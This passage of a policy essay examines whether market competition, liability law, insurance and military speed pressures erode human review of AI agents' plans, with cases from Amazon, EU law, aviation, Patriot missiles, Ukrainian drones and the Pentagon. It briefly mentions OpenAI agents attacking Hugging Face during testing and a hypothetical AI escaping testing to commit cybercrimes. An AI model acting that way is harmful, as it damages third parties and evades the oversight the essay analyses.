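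Internal documents suggest that Amazon's managers were at least worried. According to a CNBC report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Eva Roytburg, Fortune, 2026), a senior vice-president wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. This could include human approval, but it could equally mean slower releases or more automated tests. The March episode is therefore poor evidence that Amazon restored human sign-off, although many people have cited it that way.

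Three months later, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that human approval is not necessarily the gold standard. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. He offered no measurements. Swami Sivasubramanian, who is in charge of AI agents at Amazon's cloud business, made the same point in December 2026. According to Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in*, he said that someone who must approve every step may end up approving without checking.

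Sivasubramanian wants people to be "on the loop", setting limits for agents and taking responsibility for the results, instead of "in the loop", approving each step. He was also promoting Greenlight, a new Amazon service that uses mathematical proof to keep agents within set rules. A company that sells agents has an interest in telling customers they needn't approve everything, but the point about fatigue could still be right.

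Amazon's two positions are compatible if approvals are rare enough. A person with eight hours can spend an hour on each of eight requests for access to live systems, but only 72 seconds on each of 400 routine actions. It makes sense to ask for approval for the access requests and find another safeguard for the routine actions.

Limits are a weaker safeguard than an approved plan, though. The retailer could forbid its AI from giving any new supplier more than 5 percent of its orders, and the AI could obey but still choose eleven suppliers that all ship through the same port. Greenlight might prove that the system had kept the rule, but somebody would still have to notice that the rule didn't prevent the retailer from relying too heavily on one port.

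### When automated review is the better check

Dropping human review may be good engineering if automated checks catch more faults, especially if that review has already become a formality. Late in the study, the company with the doubling target deliberately began sending some of its code changes through AI review and automatic approval, so no person had to look at them.

It also saved time. Before the AI boom, the slowest tenth of accepted changes with human comments took at least 63 hours from first draft to acceptance. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times fell mainly because fewer changes waited for human review. Review time limited the speed of the work, much as it did in the retailer's calculation.

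Whether the company lost anything depends on what its people would have caught. If 100 faults reach review, an AI reviewer might catch 60 and human reviewers 40. The AI is clearly better, but if the two miss faults independently, people also catch 16 of the 40 that the AI missed, so dropping them raises the number of faults that get through from 24 to 40. If people catch only faults that the AI also catches, dropping them lets no more faults through. A manager therefore needs to know how many faults people find that the AI misses, not just which of them finds more.

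The flat rate of undone changes is consistent with either possibility, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. The misses may also not be independent, because an AI that reviews code from a similar AI may share its blind spots. If so, a person who thinks differently would be more useful than their score suggests.

A human check can also make results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better, since a person with the final say can overrule a correct answer.

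Those experiments predate today's coding agents, and a reviewer who can only send a change back does less damage than one who replaces the answer. How a company presents the decision also matters. In the 2026 experiment on approving agents' requests, a clearer display more than halved the number of unsafe requests people approved. A poor result for human checking may therefore apply only to the method of checking that was tested.

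Even an excellent automated reviewer does not meet the requirement that humans be able to check an AI's work. With such a reviewer, the rule needs a justification other than the number of errors, such as the risk that the reviewer and the AI it checks will fail in the same way, or the need for someone at the company to keep understanding its software.

### Rivalry or saving money?

Falling review rates alone don't show a race to the bottom. A company with no rivals might also drop code review to save money and be content with the result.

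Companies that explain why they are loosening human approval often give reasons unrelated to competition. The consulting firm Cognizant required people to sign off on transactions that AI agents started. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, said in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that the firm is letting agents do more by themselves as it comes to trust them, with other agents flagging the cases that a person must see. A company with no competitors could also give this reason. Christiano expected the same pattern from an AI that predicts what its user would approve and asks only occasionally.

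Others do mention rivals. Brandwine said that Amazon had to weigh the dangers of new, unproven software against the "risk of falling behind" and letting its customers down. Darren Meyer of Checkmarx, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in code, told IT Brew that pressure from the market, managers and investors to ship faster explains the fall in human review. Both are in a position to know, but neither gave an example of a company dropping a check because a named competitor had. Managers may also find it easier to blame the market than to admit they wanted to save money.

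He and colleagues studied one company, but their data can't show what effect competition had on it. Its managers wanted twice the output, and monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so the company was not simply cutting costs. It may have wanted more features to beat competitors, or just because features sell. The records cover developers' output but not what rivals were doing, and every developer worked under the same market pressure, so there is no comparison group without that pressure.

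A better test would be to follow many companies and check whether human review falls faster where competition is stronger, or after a close rival announces that it has automated its own review. If competition made no difference, the decline would more likely be due to companies simply wanting to save money.

Competition can also lead companies to offer more human control. Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google competing harder for cloud customers while security worries hold back spending on agents. Amazon responded by advertising more human control over what its agents may do, though not over each step. Sivasubramanian said that many agents never pass customers' security reviews, so a seller that can't reassure reviewers loses the sale.

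Cost savings and competition can both influence the same decision. Suppose a company would save $3 million a year by dropping human review, and would lose another $4 million in sales to faster rivals if it were the only one to keep it. If the company values the review at $5 million, it would drop it when its rivals do, but keep it if they all kept theirs. If it values the review at only $2 million, it would drop it even if its rivals promised to keep theirs.

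## Do liability, insurance and customers reward firms that keep checks?

A firm is more likely to keep human review if courts, customers and insurers make it worth keeping. In the keep-or-drop condition, courts help decide what share of the harm a firm pays for, and customers supply the trust premium. Insurers can turn a possible future loss into a yearly bill. But all three work badly for some kinds of harm, and liability can even give a firm a reason to remove human review.

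### What a firm pays when its AI causes harm

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. The victim usually has to prove that the firm was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, which courts apply to unusually dangerous activities, a firm pays even if it was careful. In an essay for the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays if a defect in its product injures someone, and in Europe the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

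Negligence and strict liability reward checking in different ways. Suppose the retailer's AI plans deliveries so tightly that an exhausted driver hits a cyclist. If the cyclist has to prove negligence, the retailer may owe nothing as long as its head of logistics reviewed the plan with reasonable care. This gives the retailer a strong reason to keep her signed approval on file, but a weaker reason to make sure she read the plan, because a court may find it hard to tell whether she did. Under strict liability, her approval is no defense, so her reviews save the retailer money only if they prevent crashes.

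Whether a firm is negligent also depends on what its rivals do. Courts often treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. If most retailers stop reading their AI's plans, a retailer that stops too will look less careless. The legal pressure to keep checks may therefore weaken as more firms drop them.

Even a firm that is clearly responsible may pay little, either because its victims can't prove their case or because it runs out of money. Take the firm from the earlier example, which gains $80 million by dropping its checks and loses a trust premium of $30 million. It keeps the checks if dropping them would add at least $50 million to its expected bill. Suppose it is worth $2 billion. Both accidents below add $100 million to the expected harm, but they add very different amounts to the firm's bill:

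| Victims' chance of winning | 10 percent added chance of a $1 billion accident | 1 percent added chance of a $10 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $40 million | $8 million |
| 90 percent | $90 million | $18 million |

*All figures are invented.*

If lawsuits are easier to win, a firm worried about the smaller accident will keep its checks. This makes almost no difference for the larger accident, because the firm could never pay more than a fifth of the damage.

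### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union has tried to make cases easier to win with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it doesn't. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

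These presumptions could reward companies that keep their AI's reasoning readable. To rebut one, a company has to explain what its system did, and a readable record would help. But the same record might show that the system had identified the danger and gone ahead, so a company that fears this may prefer not to have such records.

The Directive also leaves out much of the harm that an AI executor could do. Only people can claim under it, not companies. If the AI's plan leaves the retailer dependent on one port and a strike then empties its shelves, the retailer would have to pursue the developer under its contract or other national law, which the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves in place. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the new rules cover injuries but not money that an AI agent loses. Its example is the bank JPMorgan, which leaves such losses with the customer.

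A manufacturer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the new national laws, reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence while Germany keeps it. The defence could matter a lot for an AI whose reasoning nobody can read. Its developer might argue that the defect was impossible to find, and the victim might answer that the developer was at fault for building a system nobody could read. Courts have not yet settled the question.

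Reed Smith found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. The old rules will continue to cover products already on the market, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

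The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm that systems cause in testing, before any product is on sale. A attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall outside the new Product Liability Directive if it happened in Europe, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing and the victim was a company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parties that would have to agree to revive the proposal are divided.

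### Charging firms for near misses

None of these changes helps once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a company, because an accident ten times worse would cost the company nothing more. To get around this, Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, to reflect the larger risk.

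For example, suppose that dropping checks adds a 0.1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but a firm worth $2 billion would bear only $2 million of it. Suppose also that dropping the checks adds a 10 percent chance of a near miss. In a simplified version of Weil's scheme, the court would charge

extra damages = expected harm the firm would escape ÷ chance of a near miss

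which is $98 million divided by 0.1, or $980 million. The firm can pay that, and the possibility of having to do so makes dropping the checks $98 million more expensive.

The scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were only 1 percent, the court would have to charge the firm $9.8 billion, which it doesn't have. Weil concedes that his proposal deters only large accidents that come with more likely small ones. If an AI behaved perfectly until it could do enormous damage, the courts would have nothing to punish beforehand.

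Another problem is that a company could work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large ones, as noted in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal. It might block its AI from making unauthorised payments without examining how the AI plans. One reply in that discussion is that courts should award the highest damages where preventing the small harm would also have made the catastrophe much less likely. This is sensible, but a court would have to estimate how much less likely, for an event that has never happened.

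American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil's scheme would probably need a change in the law. He thinks the effort is worthwhile because he regards the risks developers impose on others as the central problem, and liability makes developers pay for those risks. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues against the scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a gap-filler until governments regulate properly. The table of accidents partly supports both views, because ordinary liability can do a lot about a $1 billion accident, but a $10 billion accident requires some other mechanism.

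### When the law favours the machine

So far, careful human review has either reduced a firm's legal costs or made no difference to them. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that it could also increase them. A doctor commits malpractice by falling below the standard of care that the law expects. Once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing a disease, they argue, that standard will require hospitals to use it, and a hospital that relies on human judgement instead will be open to negligence claims whenever something goes wrong.

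At first, a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. But as the machine improves, overruling it becomes a serious legal risk. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the machine in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. Overruling it every time would help 60 patients and harm 40. But if courts regard following the machine as reasonable care, she risks 40 lawsuits by overruling it and none by agreeing with it. She therefore has a reason to agree every time, even though her patients would be better off if she overruled it.

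If the machine is much better than she is, she will probably be right less often than that, and agreeing with it may be best for the patients as well. Froomkin and his co-authors worry more about the long-term effects. Hospitals would train fewer specialists, and almost all new medical records would come from patients the machine had diagnosed. If it always misread one set of symptoms, the records might contain no case in which a different diagnosis had led to better treatment. Neither the machine nor anyone watching it would necessarily detect the mistake.

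They propose changing the standard of care to require a doctor to take a meaningful part in the diagnosis. They admit that this would be expensive, since the hospital would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. They note that the wish to save money could also lead hospitals to remove doctors from diagnosis, even without lawsuits.

Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that better average results alone don't oblige doctors to rely on a machine. She thinks that duty arises only if the hospital or another institution has endorsed the system and doctors understand it well enough to judge when to follow it. If she is right, makers of medical AI would have a commercial reason to keep their systems understandable, because doctors would have no duty to rely on a system they couldn't understand.

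The danger is greatest where rejecting the AI's advice can itself hurt someone, as in medicine. If a retailer's head of logistics rejects a good plan from an AI, the company loses some money but nobody is hurt. Her manager may complain, but she is unlikely to be sued for being too cautious.

### When insurers make firms more careful

Weil now proposes combining strict liability and punitive damages with a requirement to buy insurance. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by him, the amount of cover would increase with a model's potentially dangerous abilities. Insurance can also make firms careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Whether it does more good than harm depends largely on what the insurer can see.

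Suppose a law requires the $2 billion firm to carry another $4 billion of insurance, and dropping its checks adds a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion accident. An insurer that can tell whether the firm still checks will charge $40 million more if it stops. The firm would also risk its own $2 billion, an expected loss of $20 million. With the $30 million trust premium, the checks are worth $90 million, and the firm keeps them. If the insurer can't tell, the price of insurance doesn't change, so the checks are worth only $50 million and the firm drops them.

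For smaller accidents, insurance may weaken a firm's reason to keep its checks if the insurer can't see them. If dropping the checks adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a $1 billion accident, an uninsured firm could expect to pay an extra $100 million and would keep them. If a policy covers the whole amount at a fixed price, the firm no longer has that reason to keep them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research. Insurers can charge careful customers less, make customers pay part of each claim, inspect them, set safety rules, or refuse cover. Some also pay for research; American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people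 in a crash. But insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business, or help customers avoid liability by following procedures that do little for safety.

An insurer of AI executors could easily mistake box-ticking for real review. It might require a person to approve every plan and then count the approvals, but the count would also be high at a firm whose reviewers approve plans without reading them. The number of planted faults that reviewers caught would be a better measure, and the insurer could base its price on that.

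Insurance can also make managers care about accidents they don't expect to see. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent each year, an executive who stays three years has a 97 percent chance of leaving before one happens. A higher insurance bill would arrive while she is still there.

### Why the race may matter more than bankruptcy

Trout found, to his surprise, that a lack of money to pay for accidents was not the main problem for leading AI developers, although insurance is usually thought most useful for firms in that position. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have hundreds of billions of dollars in assets and could pay that themselves. Smaller developers might go bankrupt. In 2025 he was unsure about OpenAI, which had few physical assets but could perhaps raise the money from investors. OpenAI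 has since grown a great deal, but investors may be least willing to help just after the company has caused a disaster.

He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. OpenAI's finances may explain why. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025, although its revenue the year before was only $3.7 billion, so most of that value depended on winning a large share of a future market. If keeping a check made OpenAI just 1 percent less likely to win that share, the check would cost it about $3 billion. If dropping the check added a 1 percent chance of a $20 billion liability, the expected cost would be only $200 million.

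The comparison somewhat understates the effect of liability, because an accident could also destroy the company's value. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm wants to survive as well as make money. If an accident is the most likely cause of the firm's failure, the firm may take more care than it should. If poor profits are the more likely cause, it takes too little. A developer that thinks its rivals are about to overtake it is closer to the second case.

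Higher premiums alone would not remove the pressure to drop human checks. Trout argues that if the price of insurance accurately reflects the risk, a firm in a race faces the same choice as before. An insurer makes a difference when it sets rules that its customers must follow, because it has no stake in which of them wins. If one insurer covered all the leading developers and required each of them to have people check its AI's plans, none could get ahead by dropping the checks.

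This wouldn't work if insurers competed with each other, since a developer could choose the one with the weakest rules. Trout therefore recommends a law that steers the major developers towards a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks only, ideally one they own together. Developers could not each set up their own insurer. He doesn't expect a single insurer to emerge without government action. It would also have to price disasters with no past accidents to go by, and if the developers owned it, they might all prefer lenient rules.

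Today's insurance policies do little to reward firms that keep human checks. Trout reports that existing insurance probably covers most small AI accidents, often because the policy doesn't mention AI. Very few policies explicitly covered AI risks in late 2025, though that was starting to change. Insurers were adding exclusions as losses grew, and Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI. Almost all policies already excluded war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

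Exclusions can encourage firms to keep checks, because a firm that has to pay for its AI's mistakes itself has more reason to catch them than one whose insurer pays without asking questions. Trout also notes that business customers practically require AI developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance. If these policies stop covering AI, developers may have to buy special cover from an insurer that asks how they supervise their systems.

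Governments can also give insurers more reason to ask whether anyone reads the plans of a customer's AI system, by making it easier to bring claims against the insurers. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly and lets courts presume that the system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise.

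### Would customers pay for checks they can't see?

Many AI agents fail security reviews, which suggests that business customers will pay some premium for trust, but doesn't show how much they would pay to have a person read each plan. Surveys in which people say they value trustworthy AI are also weak evidence, because respondents don't have to pay for it. A better test would offer buyers the same system with and without human review, at different prices, and record what they choose.

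Even customers who would pay more for human review may not be able to tell which sellers provide it. Suppose review costs a seller $10 a month for each customer, and customers would pay $15 more if they were sure of getting it. Every seller claims to provide it. If customers think only half of these claims are true, they will pay $7.50 more. An honest seller then loses $2.50 a month on each customer, while a dishonest one gains $7.50. As honest sellers give up, customers become more suspicious and pay even less. Honest sellers can cover the cost of review only if customers think at least two-thirds of the claims are true.

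Checking is especially hard to observe because it mostly prevents problems. The retailer's customers can see that a delivery is late, but they can't see that someone stopped a plan that would have emptied the shelves next winter, and approval records wouldn't show this either.

In economic theory, reputation, warranties and insurance can all help honest sellers. According to Trout's review, firms take less care when buyers are less able to judge a product's safety, though the value of a good reputation can partly offset this. Reputation works less well as the number of competing firms grows or their products become more alike. A seller can also offer a warranty, which is cheaper to provide if its checks really prevent accidents. JPMorgan did the opposite when it decided to leave losses with its customers. An insurer can vouch for a seller more credibly than the seller can, because the insurer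 loses money if it is wrong.

Competition can increase safety if customers can see how safe each product is. When products are otherwise very similar, a small improvement in safety may win many customers from a rival, and in some models firms spend more on safety than it is worth. The trust premium in the keep-or-drop condition then grows with competition. This could happen among companies selling AI agents to banks, which can send in auditors. It is less likely among shops, because their customers rarely know when an AI has done any planning.

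But customers mainly pay for their own safety. The retailer's customers have little reason to pay more to protect a cyclist they will never meet. Trout expects market pressure to do much less for people who aren't part of the sale, and gives the example of an AI that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Customers can't punish the developer by going elsewhere, because none of them has bought the product yet.

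### Why airlines stayed safe

Airlines compete hard on price, yet flying has become very safe. Higgins (2025) reports in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that about 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began, but the risk of dying on an American airline over the past five years was almost zero.

Liability, insurance and customer pressure are all strong in aviation. The people most at risk are the airline's own customers, a crash is impossible to hide, and investigators can usually work out which company was responsible. The damage is also small enough to pay for. Trout puts the largest airline insurance policies in the low billions of dollars, far less than the cost of the worst AI accidents that experts fear.

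But airlines also keep checks because regulators require them. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, the people who fly and maintain them, and the practices of the companies involved. It also sets the rules for flying. An airline that dropped a required check to save money could lose its permission to fly, and it knows that its American rivals face the same rules. This removes much of the fear that drives firms in an assurance game to drop their checks.

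Some competitive pressure remains even so. Trout cites a 1990 study of airlines by the economist Nancy Rose to support the finding that firms with thin profit margins tend to have less safe products. Good regulation may therefore keep a struggling airline above a minimum safety standard without making it as careful as a profitable one.

Aviation has also been slow to hand decisions to AI. Airliners have used automation for decades, but *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion piece in Aviation Week, says AI is still far from guiding them. One obstacle is that nobody has an established way to show that an AI is safe enough. At a conference covered by Aerospace America, Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford professor of aeronautics, called this the biggest challenge. Regulators and companies treat the lack of a test as a reason to wait.

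AI markets share some of these conditions. Business customers can demand evidence of checks, as airlines do from aircraft makers, and a company whose AI visibly injures its own customers may well lose their business. But many victims of an AI accident would be strangers, the cause may be hard to trace, and the damage could exceed what any firm or insurer can pay. Most firms also need no licence to let an AI act without human approval. The retailer could stop reading its AI's plans without permission, whereas an airline would have to convince a regulator that an AI was safe before replacing its pilots with it.

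## Would armed forces keep human checks against a faster enemy?

Armed forces seem to have a stronger reason than any company to let AI executors act without approval. An airline that keeps its pilots knows that its rivals must keep theirs, because the same regulator licenses them all, but two armies at war have no common regulator. An army's enemy can also find out how long its officers take to approve a shot and plan attacks that leave them less time, a danger that a retailer doesn't face.

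### When waiting for approval loses the exchange

Suppose a warship detects six missiles 30 kilometres away, each covering a kilometre per second, so they will arrive in 30 seconds. An interceptor has to leave the ship at least 12 seconds before impact. If an officer needs eight seconds to judge each missile, the number she can deal with in time is

(30 − 12) ÷ 8 = 2.25

The operator approves two interceptors, and the other four missiles get through. A computer that needs half a second per missile could respond to all six within three seconds.

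The navy could keep the officer's check by buying a better radar. A radar that detected the missiles at 60 kilometres would give her 48 seconds, just enough to judge all six. But the enemy could then fire twelve missiles. It could also build missiles twice as fast, which would again leave her time to judge only two.

She could also approve a plan for the whole attack instead of each action, by ordering the system to fire at anything that approaches from the sea above a certain speed during the next ten minutes. This meets the human-checkability requirement if she understands what the system will do under that order, including if a friendly jet flies past. Air-defence systems have had automatic modes like this for decades, so there is some evidence of how well people can judge such plans.

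### Why commanders might still want the check

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. He argues that the risk of such a weapon depends on how much damage it could do before somebody stops it. If an officer approves each shot, she can stop a faulty system after its first bad shot. A system that fires by itself may keep firing until somebody notices the fault or it runs out of ammunition.

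Weapons that run the same software can also fail together. Suppose 200 human operators each have a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. On average two will, and there is almost no chance that all of them will. Suppose instead that one program controls 200 weapons, with a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes them all attack the wrong target. The average is still two wrong attacks, but there is a 1 percent chance of 200 at once. If the targets were its own vehicles, an army could recover from losing two much more easily than from losing 200.

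An enemy will look for such faults. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 directive, which lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) among the reasons a weapon might fail. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries would manipulate its weapons to kill civilians or friendly troops.

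Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging military capabilities, has similarly argued that armed forces have little use for a weapon less reliable than the ones they already own. This is a good reason to expect caution now, but it weakens as the technology improves. Commanders who keep a human check only because the machine makes too many mistakes will drop it once the machine makes fewer than their officers do.

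Most military decisions also take much longer than a few seconds. Officers may spend days choosing which bridges to attack or how to supply a brigade, so an extra hour of human review rarely changes the result. But if AI does the rest of the planning in ten minutes, that hour becomes most of the total time, as it did for the retailer.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the crew had about a minute to decide. The crew approved the shot, but they had little time or information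 to question the system's classification.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode. Between these two accidents, a Patriot radar wrongly locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar as if it were an enemy's.

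The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. While defending against those nine attacks, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. That error rate might look excellent in a test, but it still led to two losses because almost everything in the sky was friendly.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but it was responding to a war with only nine missile attacks. If an enemy fired hundreds of missiles in an hour, waiting for approval could cause far more deaths than the accidents did.

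A commander could therefore require approval while missiles are few and friendly aircraft are common, and switch to automatic mode during a heavy attack. She would still decide when to switch, and could keep friendly aircraft out of the area first. The F/A-18 accident shows that this works only if everyone involved knows which mode the system is in and what their next order will make it do.

### Drones that lose their radio link

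In Ukraine, jamming has put more pressure on human control than the enemy's reaction time has. The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches its video and steers it by radio. Both armies jam these links, often cutting them just before the drone reaches its target. Developers have responded with software that lets the pilot mark a target and keeps the drone flying towards it if the link fails.

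Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such automation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. To hit ten targets, a unit would need about 13 or 14 drones instead of 50 to 100. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled comparison, so better pilots or weaker jamming could explain part of the difference, but an army at war would find it hard to refuse even half that improvement.

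The pilot still chooses the target, so a person judges the plan before the attack. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack in the last few seconds, for example if a car full of civilians stops beside the target. Losing that option matters little if the drone flies alone for three seconds. A drone that spends ten minutes looking for anything shaped like a tank is choosing its own target. An army could move from three seconds to ten minutes in small steps, each of which helps it cope with slightly stronger jamming.

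Both armies have also found a way to avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control. Some of their drones unreel a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio. Both use the cable even though it adds weight and limits the drone's range. Strong competition can therefore lead an army to improve the link to a human pilot, as well as to build machines that don't need one.

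Outsiders often can't tell which kind of drone carried out an attack. Public information doesn't always establish how involved people were, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). This makes it hard to measure how far either army has moved towards drones that choose targets themselves.

### Twenty seconds to approve a target

An army can also weaken a human check when its enemy isn't fast. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system, Lavender, to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six intelligence officers spoke to the magazine anonymously. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the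 time.

The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that helps analysts combine information, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' account is disputed and doesn't show how every unit worked.

If the account is right, the short reviews weren't necessary to keep up with the enemy. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking each for 15 minutes would take 9,250 hours, or just under six weeks for 30 officers working eight hours a day. Some targets might have moved in that time, but officers didn't have to decide within seconds, as a ship's crew does when a missile is about to hit.

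The pressure seems to have come from the number of targets the system produced and from commanders who wanted more. The software company that doubled its output had a similar problem, because its AI produced changes faster than people could read them. With a 10 percent error rate, up to 3,700 people would be wrongly marked as targets, and a reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man would miss most of those errors.

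### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous testing of a weapon's hardware and software.

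The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it leaves the Pentagon to decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It does require senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes a working group that advises on which weapons need this review.

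Some weapons are exempt from the review, including human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon has already accepted the need for speed as a reason for less human checking on a warship, and it reserves its strictest procedure for weapons that don't have to react so quickly.

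The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that aren't weapons. Software that only recommends targets may therefore escape the review, even if officers approve almost everything it recommends. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would shift the rules' focus from the drone that carries out a plan towards the AI that makes it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants updated definitions, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

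### Speed against risk in 2026

The policy around the directive has changed more clearly than the directive itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that it aims for an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI.

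In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, people currently start actions, but the new version envisions AI starting them while people monitor it. The doctrine says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal problems that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide any.

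The military planners explicitly name their rivals' progress as a possible reason to remove people, which is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than most companies provide. But they were describing what might happen in the future. A Pentagon official told reporters that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

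In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the early-September deadline. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when needed. An army could meet that definition by watching what a system does and stepping in afterwards, without anyone judging the system's plans first.

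The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI. That may encourage them to be careful, but a commander can't judge a plan she doesn't understand, even if she is responsible for it.

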